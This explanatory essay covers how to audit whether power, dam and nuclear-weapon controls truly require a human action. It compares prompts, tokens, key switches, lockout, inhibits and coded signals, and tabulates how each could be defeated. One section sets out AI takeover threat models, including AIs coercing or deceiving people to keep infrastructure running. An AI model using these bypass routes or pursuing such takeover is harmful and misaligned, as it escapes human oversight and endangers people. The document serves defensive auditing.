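# Auditing whether a facility's controls really require a human action

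## What does it mean for a facility to depend on a human action?

Owners of power stations, electricity grids, nuclear reactors and weapons often state that some critical operation needs a person, such as an operator to approve reconnecting a power line or a crew to refuel. An audit of human control examines the hardware and software involved to find out whether automation could do the job alone. Its methods come mostly from safety engineering and computer security. The main initial difficulty is that "needs a person" can describe very different equipment.

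### From sensor to actuator

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers, networks and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. Its basic unit is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its 2023 guide to OT security. A sensor measures a physical property such as pressure or current. A controller compares the measurement with a target and sends a command to an actuator, a device such as a valve, motor or circuit breaker that changes the physical process. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer built for this job. People follow the process on an operator display, where they can also change targets and issue commands.

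A circuit breaker in a substation is a heavy switch on a line that supplies, for example, a few thousand homes. If a branch falls on the line, the current surges. A protective relay, a device that detects electrical faults, energises the breaker's trip coil, and the breaker opens and cuts the power. Once the branch is gone, the breaker has to close again to restore power. In a typical system, the closing command starts in a control centre, where an operator selects the breaker on a display and clicks. A server turns the click into a message, and a radio or fibre link carries it to a programmable logic controller (PLC) in the substation. The PLC switches on an output, and current flows through the breaker's closing coil.

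A person could act at several points along that path. She could read the measurements and decide what to do, click on the display, turn a switch in the wire between the PLC and the coil at the substation, or work the breaker's mechanism there by hand. Her degree of control differs greatly among these points. Her click reaches the substation as a message, and any program able to send the same message will close the same breaker. According to NIST, any individual task in the systems that run grids and pipelines from a central control room can run automatically or on an operator's command, depending on the setup.

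Sometimes a facility does depend on a person to act. In one of NIST's examples, a sensor reports that a server room is too hot, and control-centre staff respond by turning on a spare air-conditioning unit. The staff are the only link between the sensor and the air conditioner until somebody puts the air conditioner on the network.

Hazardous plants add a safety system to their ordinary controls. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, distinguishes ordinary process control, which keeps the plant within normal limits, from alarms, which call for an operator's attention, and from protection systems, which act without an operator. A protection system shuts equipment down when it leaves its safe limits, or blocks a dangerous command (an interlock). Some of these systems are hardwired, meaning that they use fixed wiring, relays or mechanical parts and no software.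 Hardwiring was the usual method until the 1990s, according to *Hardware and Software Logic* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university course text, and most such logic has since moved into software. An older plant's reputation for needing its operators may date from when its protection systems were hardwired.

### One breaker, three arrangements

The substation breaker can illustrate three arrangements that people tend to run together.

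- A human gate is a human action without which the operation cannot happen. Suppose the only wire to the closing coil passes through a spring-return key switch on the substation wall. The PLC can send its command all day, and no current reaches the coil until somebody turns the key.
- A human override is a means for a person to start, stop or correct an operation that automation can also perform. Here the wire runs straight from the PLC, which closes the breaker after its own checks. The operator has one button to hold the breaker open and another to close it early. If she does nothing, it closes.
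- A staffing rule requires qualified people to be present, whether or not the equipment needs them. The company keeps a certified operator at the desk day and night, and the breaker behaves exactly as it would if the chair were empty.

A fully staffed control room may therefore contain no human gate. For example, some software restores power after faults. Once a relay has tripped a breaker, the software works out which stretch of line is faulty, isolates it and reconnects everybody else. In the version that Oracle sells to electricity distributors, Auto Mode schedules the switching by itself, while Manual Mode presents the same steps and an operator must execute them. Oracle's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Timeline* puts the start of the automatic control sequence at around 25 seconds, a figure that Oracle calls indicative.

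A visitor could see the same people at the same screens in either mode. In Auto Mode they are at most an override. In Manual Mode there is something like a gate, but it depends on a setting, and the software stays connected to the breaker in both modes. Any person or program that can change the setting can remove the gate.

Utilities also change modes on purpose. DISTRIBUTECH's *Pioneering ADMS-FLISR Validation* (2026), a conference abstract, describes a five-year programme in which the US utility DTE is bringing such software to all 3,300 of its feeders (the lines that carry power to customers). DTE's engineers began with the accuracy of manual fault location, and later steps add automatic location, then isolation and restoration in an advisory mode. An inspector who visited during an advisory phase would probably find people doing the switching, but that finding might not hold after the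 mode changed.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, use terms from AI policy to distinguish a human "on the loop", who supervises and can interrupt, from a human "in the loop", whose approval the system must have before it proceeds. They treat this as the crucial distinction among their modes of oversight, and it matches the distinction between override and gate fairly well. But their definition concerns the decision, so an approval box on a screen would satisfy it even if the breaker could also close by a path that bypasses the box. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI security risk in critical infrastructure, similarly cautions against assuming human control from "nominal override authority".

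### Why keep a person in the path

Regulators who rely on an operator's judgement want to know that the equipment will not proceed without it. A newer reason to check comes from the debate over misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Some people in that debate argue that such systems could not run or seize physical infrastructure while critical steps still require human action.

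Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, made a version of the argument in January 2026. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply and robots that support them, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. AIs would need to reach that point before killing everyone, she writes, "or else they would be taking themselves down with us". For example, if people still build and maintain the power plants, AIs left alone might struggle to deploy robots fast enough to keep the grid running, though she says they might find a creative way out.

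That dependence may be worth keeping deliberately if it protects people. Hiroshi Okamoto, chief technology officer of the Japanese network company TEPCO Power Grid, argues for this in the case of electricity in *Sovereignty by Design*. He wants the authority to limit or suspend power to AI computation to stay with people, physically and organisationally separate from any software that AI manages. Tamper-resistant hardware would fix the ultimate limits, and cooling and fire suppression would run on independent circuits. His model is the reactor shutdown circuit, which no software can override. As described, this is closer to a human override than to a gate, because the power would stay on unless people cut it. To make it a gate, the dependence would have to be on people renewing the power before it lapsed.

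The main reply is that an AI could gain the means to act physically. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, that AIs without bodies could tele-operate robots, or recruit human allies through deception, threats or genuine promises of good treatment later. Cotra accepts much of this. She thinks AIs might coerce or manipulate people into building what the AIs lack, and might even hold firm control of the world while still depending on human labour.

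The remaining protection depends on how many people the machines would need, and for how long. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about this by decades. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics, gives a median of 50 years for self-sufficient AI. He expects robots to do 99% of many jobs and people to remain necessary for the last 1%, scattered across the world's mines, crawl spaces and telephone poles. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. She guesses that today's AI population depends on the work of tens of millions of people, and she worries about that number falling, because once AIs need only thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to keep them running.

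AI agents can already hire people for small jobs. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes RentAHuman, a marketplace with more than 11,000 job ads in February 2026. One agent that was helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. Gates are still useful, since getting someone to close a breaker in a locked substation is much harder than getting beer delivered. But the example suggests that their value lies in forcing whoever wants the operation to obtain a human action. That is a serious obstacle if few people hold the key and they understand what turning it will do, but a slight one if any passer-by could turn it or if the keyholder approves whatever appears on the screen. Robots raise a separate difficulty, because a key switch responds to torque and nothing in the wiring distinguishes a hand from a gripper.

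### Operations slow enough to wait

Much of what a control system does happens too fast for a person to approve it first. Lundteigen gives the switching time of an ordinary electromagnetic relay as 5 to 15 milliseconds, and fault current can damage equipment long before a person has read the alarm. Protective relays therefore carry their own programming, and NIST notes that in most cases such devices can act without instructions from the control centre. Frequency control is unsuitable for human approval because it is continuous. Generation has to match demand from moment to moment to hold a grid at 50 or 60 hertz, so automatic equipment constantly adjusts the generators and there is no single event for anyone to approve.

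A gate suits slow operations where somebody chooses the moment, such as reconnecting customers after a fault, refuelling a reactor or opening a spillway at a dam. Sharma and Pursiainen make a similar distinction, assigning millisecond load balancing to full automation and service restoration to human approval. The substation breaker has to open automatically on a fault, but closing it afterwards can have a gate. Even where the breaker cannot reclose without an operator, the general claim that "the breaker needs an operator" is therefore false.

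Utilities are automating restoration anyway, and they have good reasons. Many of them count an interruption as sustained once it lasts more than five minutes, which leaves little time for a person to diagnose a fault and plan the switching. T&D World, a trade magazine, estimates that finding the fault manually takes perhaps 45 to 60 minutes, or 20 to 30% of the whole outage. Most of that delay comes from the search, so a design could automate the search and the planning but still leave the final switching to a person. Restoration would then have to wait for that person to respond.

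Safety engineers also object that people make mistakes. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action 1 time in 10 when a safety function requires it. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may improve this to 1 in 100, the best figure HSE allows. Extra manual steps make failure more likely. If two people must both act and each independently fails 1 time in 10, the operation fails 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²).

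These figures measure failure to act, so their importance depends on what happens when nobody acts. They are a strong argument against relying on a person for an operation that must happen to keep people safe, such as starting emergency cooling. They matter much less where inaction is the safe outcome. If nobody turns the key, the breaker stays open and the homes stay without power, which is costly, and dangerous for some customers, but does not electrocute a repair crew. A spillway carries risks either way, since opening it needlessly can flood people downstream and failing to open it in a storm can let water overtop the dam. The figures also exclude cases where an operator turns the key at the wrong time, while the crew is still on the line. NIST regards human oversight and control as essential in most safety-critical operations, so not all engineering advice favours removing people.

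### The question for an inspector

For each operation, the auditor asks whether there is a human-free route, meaning any sequence of events that operates the actuator without the required human action. The sequence might begin with a command from the control centre, a changed setting, an electrical fault or a robot with a key. It might also come through the maintenance connection. NIST observes that field sites often have remote access for diagnostics and repairs, usually over a separate line. A drawing of the normal command path could easily omit that line.

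A claim that a facility depends on a human action means little unless it specifies the action and links it to each occurrence of the operation. Someone switched the restoration software into Auto Mode, for example, but if earlier actions like that counted, almost every automated facility would depend on people.

A facility doesn't depend on a human action if any working route bypasses it, and even a thousand logged closings by operators can't rule out a route that nobody has used yet. So for the substation breaker, the claim to test is that after a trip it stays open until someone in the substation turns the key for that particular closing, whatever commands arrive from the control centre, the PLC or the maintenance line.

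## Which designs make a human action physically necessary?

With enough effort, someone could automate the human action in almost any control design, but the kind of effort depends on the design. Depending on how a utility has built its substation, closing a breaker without an operator might require changing software, forging a credential, altering the wiring or moving a physical object such as a key.

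This order roughly follows conversion time, which is the time an owner would need to automate a step that now requires a person. A utility can send a software update to hundreds of substations in an afternoon, but someone has to drive to each one to rewire it. The order is a less reliable guide to security, because a well-guarded cryptographic key may be much harder to get than a screwdriver.

### Prompts and login tokens

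The simplest design is a confirmation prompt. The operator selects a breaker, the display shows a prompt to confirm closing it, and she clicks again. NASA's *HR-34*, a page in the agency's software engineering handbook, recommends a similar design for critical spacecraft commands. The operator sees a prompt such as "Are you sure you want to disable Primary Control String A?", and the software then checks that a backup is working before it carries out the command. Disabling the backup as well takes two independent commands.

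NASA intends these steps to catch mistakes, and they do give an operator who has selected the wrong breaker a second chance to notice. But a program can supply the second click as easily as the first. In Lundteigen's example of a motor-control program, one line runs the motor if a value called Start_Button is true or the motor is already running, unless somebody presses stop. If an engineer replaced that value with the constant "true", the motor would start by itself, and the start button still on the panel would have no effect.

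An inspector also needs to know which computer enforces the prompt. If only the operator's display enforces it, a second program can send the command straight to the PLC without any change to the existing software. If the PLC refuses to close the breaker without an approval, somebody has to change the PLC's program or fake the approval to bypass the prompt.

Login tokens make it harder for a program to imitate an operator. A token is a small device, such as a smart card or a USB key, that holds a secret number and never reveals it. When the operator logs in, the server sends a random challenge, and the token uses the secret to compute a reply, which the server checks. A program without access to the token can't produce the right reply. But this exchange usually happens only at login. If the session then stays open for an eight-hour shift, any program running on the operator's workstation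 may be able to send commands through it.

A stronger arrangement has the token sign each command separately, after the operator touches the token. The signature would cover the breaker's identity, the action and a serial number, so that nobody could reuse an old approval. A device next to the breaker would check the signature, so the computers in between could carry a command but couldn't create one. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) applies similar reasoning to nuclear commands. It treats a component as having no safety impact on an encryption-protected signal if the component passes the signal along without being able to interpret or alter it.

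Even then, the operator has to trust her screen, since a compromised workstation could show her one command and send the token a different one to sign. Anyone who can replace the software that checks the signatures doesn't need the token.

### Checking that somebody is there

A physical-presence check tries to establish that a person is standing at the equipment. Mohan and Khurana (2015) proposed one in *Physical Presence Verification By An Industrial Control System Controller*, a patent application for Honeywell, which makes industrial controls. Their controller would accept safety-critical operations only from a user who is physically at the controller, while remote users could still do everything else. In their example of a nuclear plant, a user would have to be at the controller to change the temperature at which cooling starts, but could read the current setting remotely.

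The user shows she is present by pressing a button. An ordinary button press reaches the processor as a software event, which an intruder on the network might be able to fake. Mohan and Khurana therefore add a pressure sensor under the button, with its own wire to a secure processor, which accepts the press only if both the sensor signal and the software event arrive. They list fingerprint scanners and passwords entered at the controller as alternatives. Passwords seem weaker, because a program can store one and might be able to enter it if the controller can't reliably tell its own keyboard from a remote one.

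This is a good defence against a remote user, which is its stated purpose, but it has two gaps as a way to require a human action. First, the processor still makes the decision by running stored instructions, so anyone who can rewrite them can delete the check, and the output wire has no physical break that would stop the command. Second, the check applies only to requests from users. Unless the designers extend it to the controller's own program, the plant could require a person to be present to change a valve by hand while the automatic sequence moves the same valve with nobody there.

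Many PLCs already have a simpler physical control, a key switch that selects between running the existing program and accepting a new one. Keeping the switch in the "run" position can make a human action necessary to change the automation, but not to close the breaker. Owners have sometimes left the key in the wrong position.

### Buttons in the wire

A pushbutton makes a human action physically necessary when the current that drives the actuator has to pass through the button's own contacts. The PLC then can't operate the actuator until somebody presses the button or alters the wiring. But "hardwired pushbutton" can also mean a button wired to an input of the PLC, where the program reads the input and determines the response. In that design, a software change alone can replace the person. The two buttons can look identical from the front of the panel.

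Drawings can hide whether a button physically interrupts a circuit or is only an input to a program. Lundteigen explains that ladder diagrams, a standard way of programming a PLC, are made to look like relay circuits so that electricians can read them. A printed diagram may therefore show a pushbutton in series with a coil when both are only names in a program. The inspector has to follow the actual wire from the button to the next terminal.

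An auditor also has to know the switch's resting position. Lundteigen describes a motor in a teaching laboratory whose power passes through a manual safety switch and then through three contactors, which are heavy-duty relays. Software can close the contactors but not the manual switch. However, the manual switch is normally closed, and a worker opens it to cut the power for maintenance. While it is closed, the motor can start without a human action, so the switch is an override rather than a gate. To make it a gate, the designers would need a switch that stays open at rest and springs open again after each use.

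The spring returns the switch if the operator forgets to, but an operator can still tape the button down to save time. Some circuits therefore require the operator to release the button and press it again before each operation. If the PLC checks for the release, part of the gate depends on software again. A relay circuit can make the same check without software.

Hardwired gates have some advantages. Lundteigen notes that hardwired functions are usually simple enough to verify and fail in well-understood ways, and that changing them takes more labour than changing software. The wiring becomes hard to manage as the number of functions grows, but a gate may need only one switch in one circuit. Some of the manual controls in reactors are also hardwired.

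A button can still fail in a way that lets the machine run without anyone pressing it. *Guidelines for Application and Use of Interlock Safety Devices* (1981), from NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety research, describes an industrial press that was supposed to move only when two operators were both pressing their buttons. In October 1967 it came down on a worker's hand while he was pressing only his own right-hand button. Investigators traced the accident to a switch with a broken case in the left-hand control, though from the outside the press still appeared to need both buttons.

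Wiring can also include a deliberate bypass. In Lundteigen's example of a shutdown circuit, pressing a bypass button energises a relay that keeps the plant running even when a sensor would otherwise trigger a shutdown. Maintenance staff have good reasons to want such bypasses. A similar relay across the substation's key switch would let current reach the closing coil with nobody at the key, and if the PLC could operate that relay, the gate would depend on software again.

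### Keys, links and personal locks

A removable link is a short piece of conductor, or a plug, that completes a circuit when somebody puts it in place. If the link is in a locked cabinet across town, no command can close the gap in the circuit. A removable key can have the same effect if the switch won't turn without it and the key comes out only in the "off" position. If the key also comes out in the "on" position, an operator can turn the switch on once and remove the key, and the PLC can then control the breaker indefinitely.

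To replace the person who turns a key switch, automation would have to move a physical object. A small motor attached to a key left permanently in the switch would be enough, so an inspector would ask who holds the key and how many copies there are.

*The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (29 CFR 1910.147), a rule from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, requires employers to isolate a machine from its energy sources before anyone services it, if an unexpected start could cause injury. They must use an energy isolating device, which the rule defines as a mechanical device that physically prevents the transmission or release of energy. The definition includes manually operated circuit breakers, disconnect switches, pipeline valves and blocks that hold a part still, but excludes push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices.

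Turning a motor's selector switch to "off" removes the signal from a contactor, which should then open and cut the power. But the contactor's contacts may have welded together, a short circuit may supply the missing signal, or a PLC may have another way to operate the contactor. A worker with her arm in the machine would be relying on none of these happening. A disconnect switch doesn't depend on the contactor, because it opens the power conductors themselves.

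The key switch in the substation doesn't meet this definition either, because it blocks only the command to the closing coil. In many breakers, a compressed spring closes the contacts, and the coil only releases a latch. Someone at the mechanism could release the latch by hand, and a mechanical fault might release it too. A repair crew would want a separate switch in the line itself to be open and padlocked. An inspector would also need to examine the spring and latch before accepting that the breaker stays open until someone turns the key.

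Once workers have put the isolating device in its safe position, they lock it there. Each lock must identify the employee who applied it, and only the employees doing the servicing may apply one. Suppose three people are repairing a pump. If their supervisor held the only lock, their safety would depend on the supervisor knowing where all three were. With three personal locks on the same switch, the pump can't start until each person has come out and removed her own. There is a special procedure for removing a lock whose owner has gone home.

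OSHA allows a warning tag instead of a lock in some circumstances, but workers who use tags must learn that tags provide no physical restraint and "may evoke a false sense of security". An employer that uses a tag where a lock would fit must show that the protection is equivalent, which involves an extra measure such as removing part of the circuit or taking the handle off a valve. A confirmation prompt resembles a tag because it is a reminder to think again and leaves the machinery connected.

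Lockout makes a human action necessary only while the locks are on. After the repair, the pump may start and stop automatically. To make the action necessary every time, staff would have to put the padlock back on after every operation. The rule also says only that a lock should withstand removal without excessive force or unusual techniques, such as using bolt cutters, which is enough to stop a colleague in a hurry but not an intruder with tools.

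Owners sometimes remove physical barriers themselves. In another NIOSH case, a plastic-bottle trimmer had safety doors that stopped the machine when opened. The manufacturer had attached them with a half-inch rod and eight quarter-inch bolts. A manager had the doors removed so that operators could reach jammed bottles more easily, and the machine later injured a worker's hand.

OSHA's rule doesn't cover the substation because it excludes installations under the exclusive control of electric utilities for generating, transmitting and distributing power. OSHA (1989) left those to separate rulemaking when it issued the rule. An inspector can still use the rule's definition to check whether each switch in a claimed gate blocks the energy or only the command.

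### Counting inhibits

NASA uses the term "inhibit" for a physical break between an energy source and the function it drives. For example, a satellite in the Space Shuttle's cargo bay might have had three valves in series between its fuel and its thruster, and each closed valve would have been an inhibit. NASA's safety rules for shuttle payloads required two independent inhibits if accidental operation of a function could cause a critical hazard, and three if it could cause a catastrophic one, such as the death of an astronaut.

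The number of inhibits is meaningful only if they fail independently. If each of three inhibits fails one time in a thousand and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a billion (0.001³). If one faulty circuit can open all three valves, the chance that all three fail is the failure rate of that circuit. The shuttle rules therefore limited how much protection a single computer could provide. They assumed that one failure could make a computer lose control of a hazardous system, however many valves it operated. When a computer ran a system with catastrophic potential, at least one control on the hazard had to be independent of that computer.

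It also helps to know whether an inhibit is actually in place. Lundteigen describes safety relays whose sets of contacts are mechanically linked so that they can't move separately. One set can carry the power while another shows the relay's position. Such a relay would probably have revealed a fault like the one in the press, if the circuit had been designed to stop when the two sets disagreed.

Inhibit counting is useful to an auditor, but it is meant to stop a hazardous function from operating by accident, not to establish that a person must act. Three inhibits controlled by three separate computers could satisfy the count without requiring a person. The arithmetic also assumes random failures, so it doesn't account for a program that deliberately sends three commands in the right order. To test whether a human action is required, the inspector would set aside every inhibit that software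 can remove and see whether any remain.

### Two people, a code and a pattern

Nuclear weapons are the strictest published case. Two U.S. Air Force manuals set safety criteria for them. AFMAN 91-119 covers software, including encrypted signals, and AFMAN 91-118 covers the design of the whole weapon system. The design manual, as amended by the U.S. Air Force's *Department of the Air Force Guidance Memorandum to DAFMAN 91-118* (2023), describes two ways to control a critical function. Under the Energy Control Concept, safety depends on blocking the energy that would operate the device. The substation's key switch is an example, because current from any source would operate the device if it reached the coil. Under the Information Control Concept, the device responds only to a particular coded signal. Many deployed systems use the second concept or a combination of the two.

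The two-person rule is partly a staffing procedure and partly built into the controls. An older U.S. Air Force instruction establishes "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task, both certified under a programme that screens people for reliability. The U.S. Air Force's design manual requires an aircraft with more than one crew member to have separate consent controls, far enough apart to require independent actions by different people. If one person is to fly the aircraft in combat, ground staff can set a bypass beforehand, but the design must prevent anyone from activating it in flight.

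For ground-launched missiles, the manual originally required a design that would stop any one operator from transmitting the authorisation or launch command. The 2023 memorandum changed "or" to "and" without explanation. One could read the new wording as permitting a single operator to send either command, but not both. An inspector would have to ask which reading the designers used.

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents a weapon from being used until somebody enters the right code. The design manual gives it as one example of a feature that controls authorisation. The code must come through secure command channels, so the people beside the weapon don't have everything they need to use it until the code arrives. The system must also limit the number of wrong attempts and show a lasting indication of any attack on the device, which only authorised staff can reset. On its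 own, the lock proves that whoever entered the code had obtained it, but not that a human pressed the keys.

The "unique signal", developed at Sandia National Laboratories, guards against a different danger, that of an accident preparing a weapon for use. In a fire or a crash, damaged wires may touch and send stray voltages into the weapon, which might be enough if a simple pulse of current could prepare it. The weapon therefore has a barrier called a strong link, which opens only to a carefully chosen sequence of two kinds of event, like a series of longs and shorts. The design manual treats this sequence as an unambiguous indication that a person intends to use the weapon.

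A random series of 20 such events would match one particular pattern about once in a million tries (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). But real faults are not random. A chattering relay might switch on and off regularly, so designers have to choose patterns that ordinary faults are unlikely to produce. The manual requires that, in normal conditions, the chance of sending this signal inadvertently be below one in a million over the lifetime of each aircraft or other delivery vehicle.

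A rare pattern gives little protection if the machine has a copy ready to send, because one misplaced jump in the software could then transmit it. The design manual requires the information for the signal to be physically unavailable to the device that generates it until the moment of use. The U.S. Air Force's software manual also prohibits programs and configuration files from containing the pattern in directly usable form, and it allows the software to assemble the pattern only as a result of an operator's action. After sending the pattern, the software must overwrite every memory location that held it. The software may not try to repair a damaged signal, except through standard error correction, because a repair routine could turn a nearly correct pattern into a valid one.

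An ordinary PLC holds everything it needs to close a breaker, and a person's approval is only a condition that its program checks. With the unique signal, the person's action supplies something the system lacks. In principle, a substation could work similarly if the operator's key carried part of the closing command and the breaker's own hardware rejected any command without that part. This would stop a faulty program, but it might not stop a capable attacker who recorded the command and replayed it, unless the command changed each time. The unique signal guards mainly against accidents. It controls prearming, which the design manual requires to be separate and independent from authorisation.

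Some nuclear controls are mechanical or electrical. On certain older weapons, the crew's consent switch must be hardwired and interrupt power to the prearming circuit. Aircraft must also have a reversible lock that physically prevents the weapon's release, even if the release mechanism applies its full force. Unlocking it takes two separate human actions.

### How much a nuclear weapon may do by itself

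Under the software manual's rule on overrides and gates, designers should avoid systems in which a person has to act to prevent a critical step. Its example is a weapon that automatically prearms unless the operator activates a switch. Consent must also be easy to withdraw, so one human action must be enough to cancel earlier commands at any point before release or launch.

Starting is harder, because the software may send the final, irreversible command only after two distinct human affirmations that nobody could give by accident. But the same paragraph allows software to automate that command if people gave the required affirmations earlier in the sequence. An aircraft's computer might then choose the exact moment of release. So even in this strict case, the necessary human action need not be the last step. For aircraft that can release several nuclear weapons, the design manual requires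 human intent for each target. This ties consent to particular uses, although in some circumstances the system may hold that consent until release.

The software manual also suggests a small separate device that disables all critical functions if it stops receiving a regular "keep alive" message from the main processor. Okamoto's power cutoff would need a similar renewal to become a gate. Here, though, the processor sends the message, so the device can detect that the processor has failed but not that a person is absent. In a human gate, a person would have to provide the renewal by hand.

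One of the Air Force's numerical limits is that the chance of a fully assembled ground-launched missile launching inadvertently in normal conditions must be less than one in a trillion over its lifetime. These limits cover faults and failures. Separate standards cover deliberate unauthorised launches. The design manual doesn't print those standards, and designers have to request them from the Air Force's safety staff.

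### Who certifies a weapon system

The Nuclear Weapons Safety Branch of the Air Force Safety Center decides which criteria apply and whether a programme meets them. The programme office, which manages the weapon's development, must give the branch an analysis that traces each critical signal from the human action to the function it activates. The analysis must list every component along the way and describe how each could affect the signal.

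For the most sensitive software, a separate organisation then carries out a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis, which looks for sabotage as well as the unintentional defects that other reviews assume. The reviewers must be managerially, financially and technically independent of the developer, and they keep their methods secret from it. The developer may not hire them onto the same software programme for at least three years. The manual advises the reviewers to rebuild the software from its source code and compare it, bit for bit, with the version the developer delivered. If they find anything that looks like sabotage, they report it directly to the safety branch.

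The bit-for-bit comparison is particularly valuable because reviewers might otherwise approve one program while the weapon runs another. Reviewers must also do their final checks with the production software, on hardware equivalent to the real system or on a simulation they can show to be equivalent. An auditor of a power station would rarely have anything like this access.

The design manual states that hardware certification covers designs, which the branch evaluates before anyone makes the components. The branch has no obligation to confirm that the manufacturer built them to the agreed specification. Its certificate is therefore evidence about the design, and other evidence is needed to establish how the weapon was built. Existing systems may also stay in service without changes to meet newer criteria, and programmes can obtain formal deviations from individual requirements.

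The software criteria may have changed. Specialists met in June 2025 to rewrite the software manual, and the U.S. Air Force expected to publish the new version later that year, according to its *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025).

### A lock set to zeros

A well-designed lock also needs a secure setting. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s who later became a prominent scholar of nuclear command, wrote in 2004 that the coded locks on those missiles had been set to all zeros. By his account, Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, had worried that a real code might delay a wartime launch. He recalled that crews had a checklist item to make sure the dials showed only zeros, and that this lasted until 1977. The Air Force denied his account in 2014, stating that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch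 a Minuteman.

The two accounts disagree about how the locks were set, not how they were designed. If Blair was right, an inspector who examined the hardware would have found working locks that rejected wrong codes. To learn that they gave no protection, she would have had to check how the command chose its codes and who knew them. Launch officers would still have had to turn their keys together, but an all-zero code would have removed the need for permission from above, which was one of the human actions the system was supposed to require.

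Today's design manual requires that, before an order arrives, a missile system not contain enough information to generate a launch. A code that everyone knows in advance would defeat that requirement, however good the lock is.

### The designs compared

In this table, "defeat" means getting the operation to happen without the human action that the design is supposed to require.

| Design | What it proves | What would defeat it | What an inspector would look at |
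|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation prompt | The software received an approval | A changed program, or a command that skips the display | Which computer enforces the prompt, and what else can send commands |
| Login token | The token was available at login | A program using the open session | How long sessions last, and what each login permits |
| Token that signs each command | Someone or something touched the token for that command | A stolen token, a misleading screen or a changed checker | Where the signature check happens, and who can alter it |
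| Physical-presence check | Something pressed the button at the controller | Changed controller software, or a device on the button | The sensor's wiring, and whether the check covers automatic commands |
| Spring-return button in the actuator's supply | Current passed through the button's contacts | A jumper wire, a failed contact or a taped button | The wire from end to end, the resting position and any bypass |
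| Removable key or link | Someone or something put the object in place | A copy, a robot, or a key left in the switch | Who holds the keys, and whether they come out only when "off" |
| Personal lock | The isolating device stays put while the lock is on | Cutting the lock, or another energy source | What the lock holds shut, and whether staff replace it after each use |
| Independent inhibits | Several breaks must close before the function operates | A shared cause, or software that controls them all | What drives each inhibit, and which ones software can't remove |
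| Two-person control | Two separate controls operated | Collusion, one person working both, or a broken switch | The distance between the controls, and any single-person bypass |
| Permissive action link | Whoever entered the code had obtained it | A leaked or predictable code, or a bypass of the lock | How staff choose and protect codes, and signs of tampering |
| Unique signal | The strong link received the intended pattern | A stored or recorded copy of the pattern | Where the information comes from, and whether the system erases it |

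## How can a reviewer find every route to the equipment?

A well-made key switch in one wire gives no protection if a second wire reaches the same motor, so the reviewer has to look for every route to the actuator, including any the designers forgot or never knew about.

### Working backwards from the actuator

A reviewer can look for every route to the equipment by starting at the actuator, where they all end. If she starts in the control room instead and follows the operator's command towards the equipment, she traces only the route that the designers intended and could miss another that joins it further along.

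Suppose a dam has a spillway gate, a heavy steel door that an electric motor raises to let water out of the reservoir. The owner says the gate can't open unless someone at the dam acts. The reviewer first writes down the operation as a physical event, "the gate rises off its sill", rather than as "the controller sends an open command", which would leave out anything that moves the gate without a command.

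Next, the reviewer lists everything that could raise the equipment. In this invented example, it has a motor, a hand crank and a counterweight that could lift it if the brake released. The crank needs a person or something else to turn it. An electrical signal releases the brake, so she has to investigate the brake separately.

The motor gets its current through a contactor, so the reviewer follows each wire on the contactor's coil back to its source. Some wires lead to a switch. Others lead to a PLC output, and she has to continue tracing in software. She looks for each line of the program that can turn the output on, then for the inputs, timers and stored values that those lines use, and then for any other device that can write those values. She also checks the programming tools, because many of them let a technician force an output on regardless of the program.

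The reviewer follows the network from the PLC to the control centre, the maintenance workstation and any laptop a contractor plugs in. The route may extend beyond the site. If a supplier can replace the PLC's program through a remote connection, anyone who controls the supplier's computers may be able to run the motor.

The reviewer can stop following a branch when she reaches a required human action that nothing closer to the motor can replace. If the branch ends at a timer, a sensor or a distant program with no such action on the way, she has found a human-free route. If she can't follow a branch, perhaps because a supplier won't release its code, she should treat it as human-free until somebody shows otherwise.

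Most of the difficulty is in finding routes through digital systems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Technical Basis to Review Hazard Analysis of Digital Safety Systems*, written for its licensing staff, points out that connections in analogue and mechanical systems are visible as wires and pipes, while those in digital systems are less obvious. Two controllers might be in separate cabinets with separate power supplies and still rely on the same data. If nobody recognises such a connection, the equipment may be less independent than it looks.

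### One press, one opening

The reviewer also needs an exact statement to test the routes against. A first attempt might be that the spillway gate never opens unless somebody has pressed the button. More formally:

*Whenever the spillway gate starts to open at a time t, somebody pressed the button at some time s, where s ≤ t.*

This is too weak because an engineer could satisfy it forever by pressing the button once, on the day the dam came into service. The PLC could then open the spillway gate by itself every night.

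Pakonen, Buzhinsky and Björkman (2021), in *Model checking reveals design issues leading to spurious actuation*, describe the same problem in the control logic of nuclear plants. Their basic formula requires a request at some time before each actuation, but a single request satisfies it however many actuations follow. Their stronger formula adds that no actuation may have finished since that request. A version for the spillway would be:

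*Whenever the spillway gate starts to open at a time t, somebody pressed the button at some time s, where s ≤ t, and the spillway gate did not start to open at any time u with s ≤ u < t.*

Each press now allows at most one opening. A press at 9:00 can account for an opening at 9:01, but another opening at 9:30 needs another press.

"Pressed" has to mean the moment when the button goes from released to pressed, since otherwise a taped-down button would count as a new press at every instant. US safety law has a similar rule for machines that stamp metal. OSHA requires an "antirepeat feature" on presses where the operator uses both hands to start a single stroke. Under *29 C.F.R. Subpart O*, this means the operator must release all the controls before another stroke can start. In a letter about one press, OSHA (1992) explained that tying down one button of a correctly adjusted two-hand control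 should leave the machine inoperable, because the operator has to press both buttons at nearly the same time.

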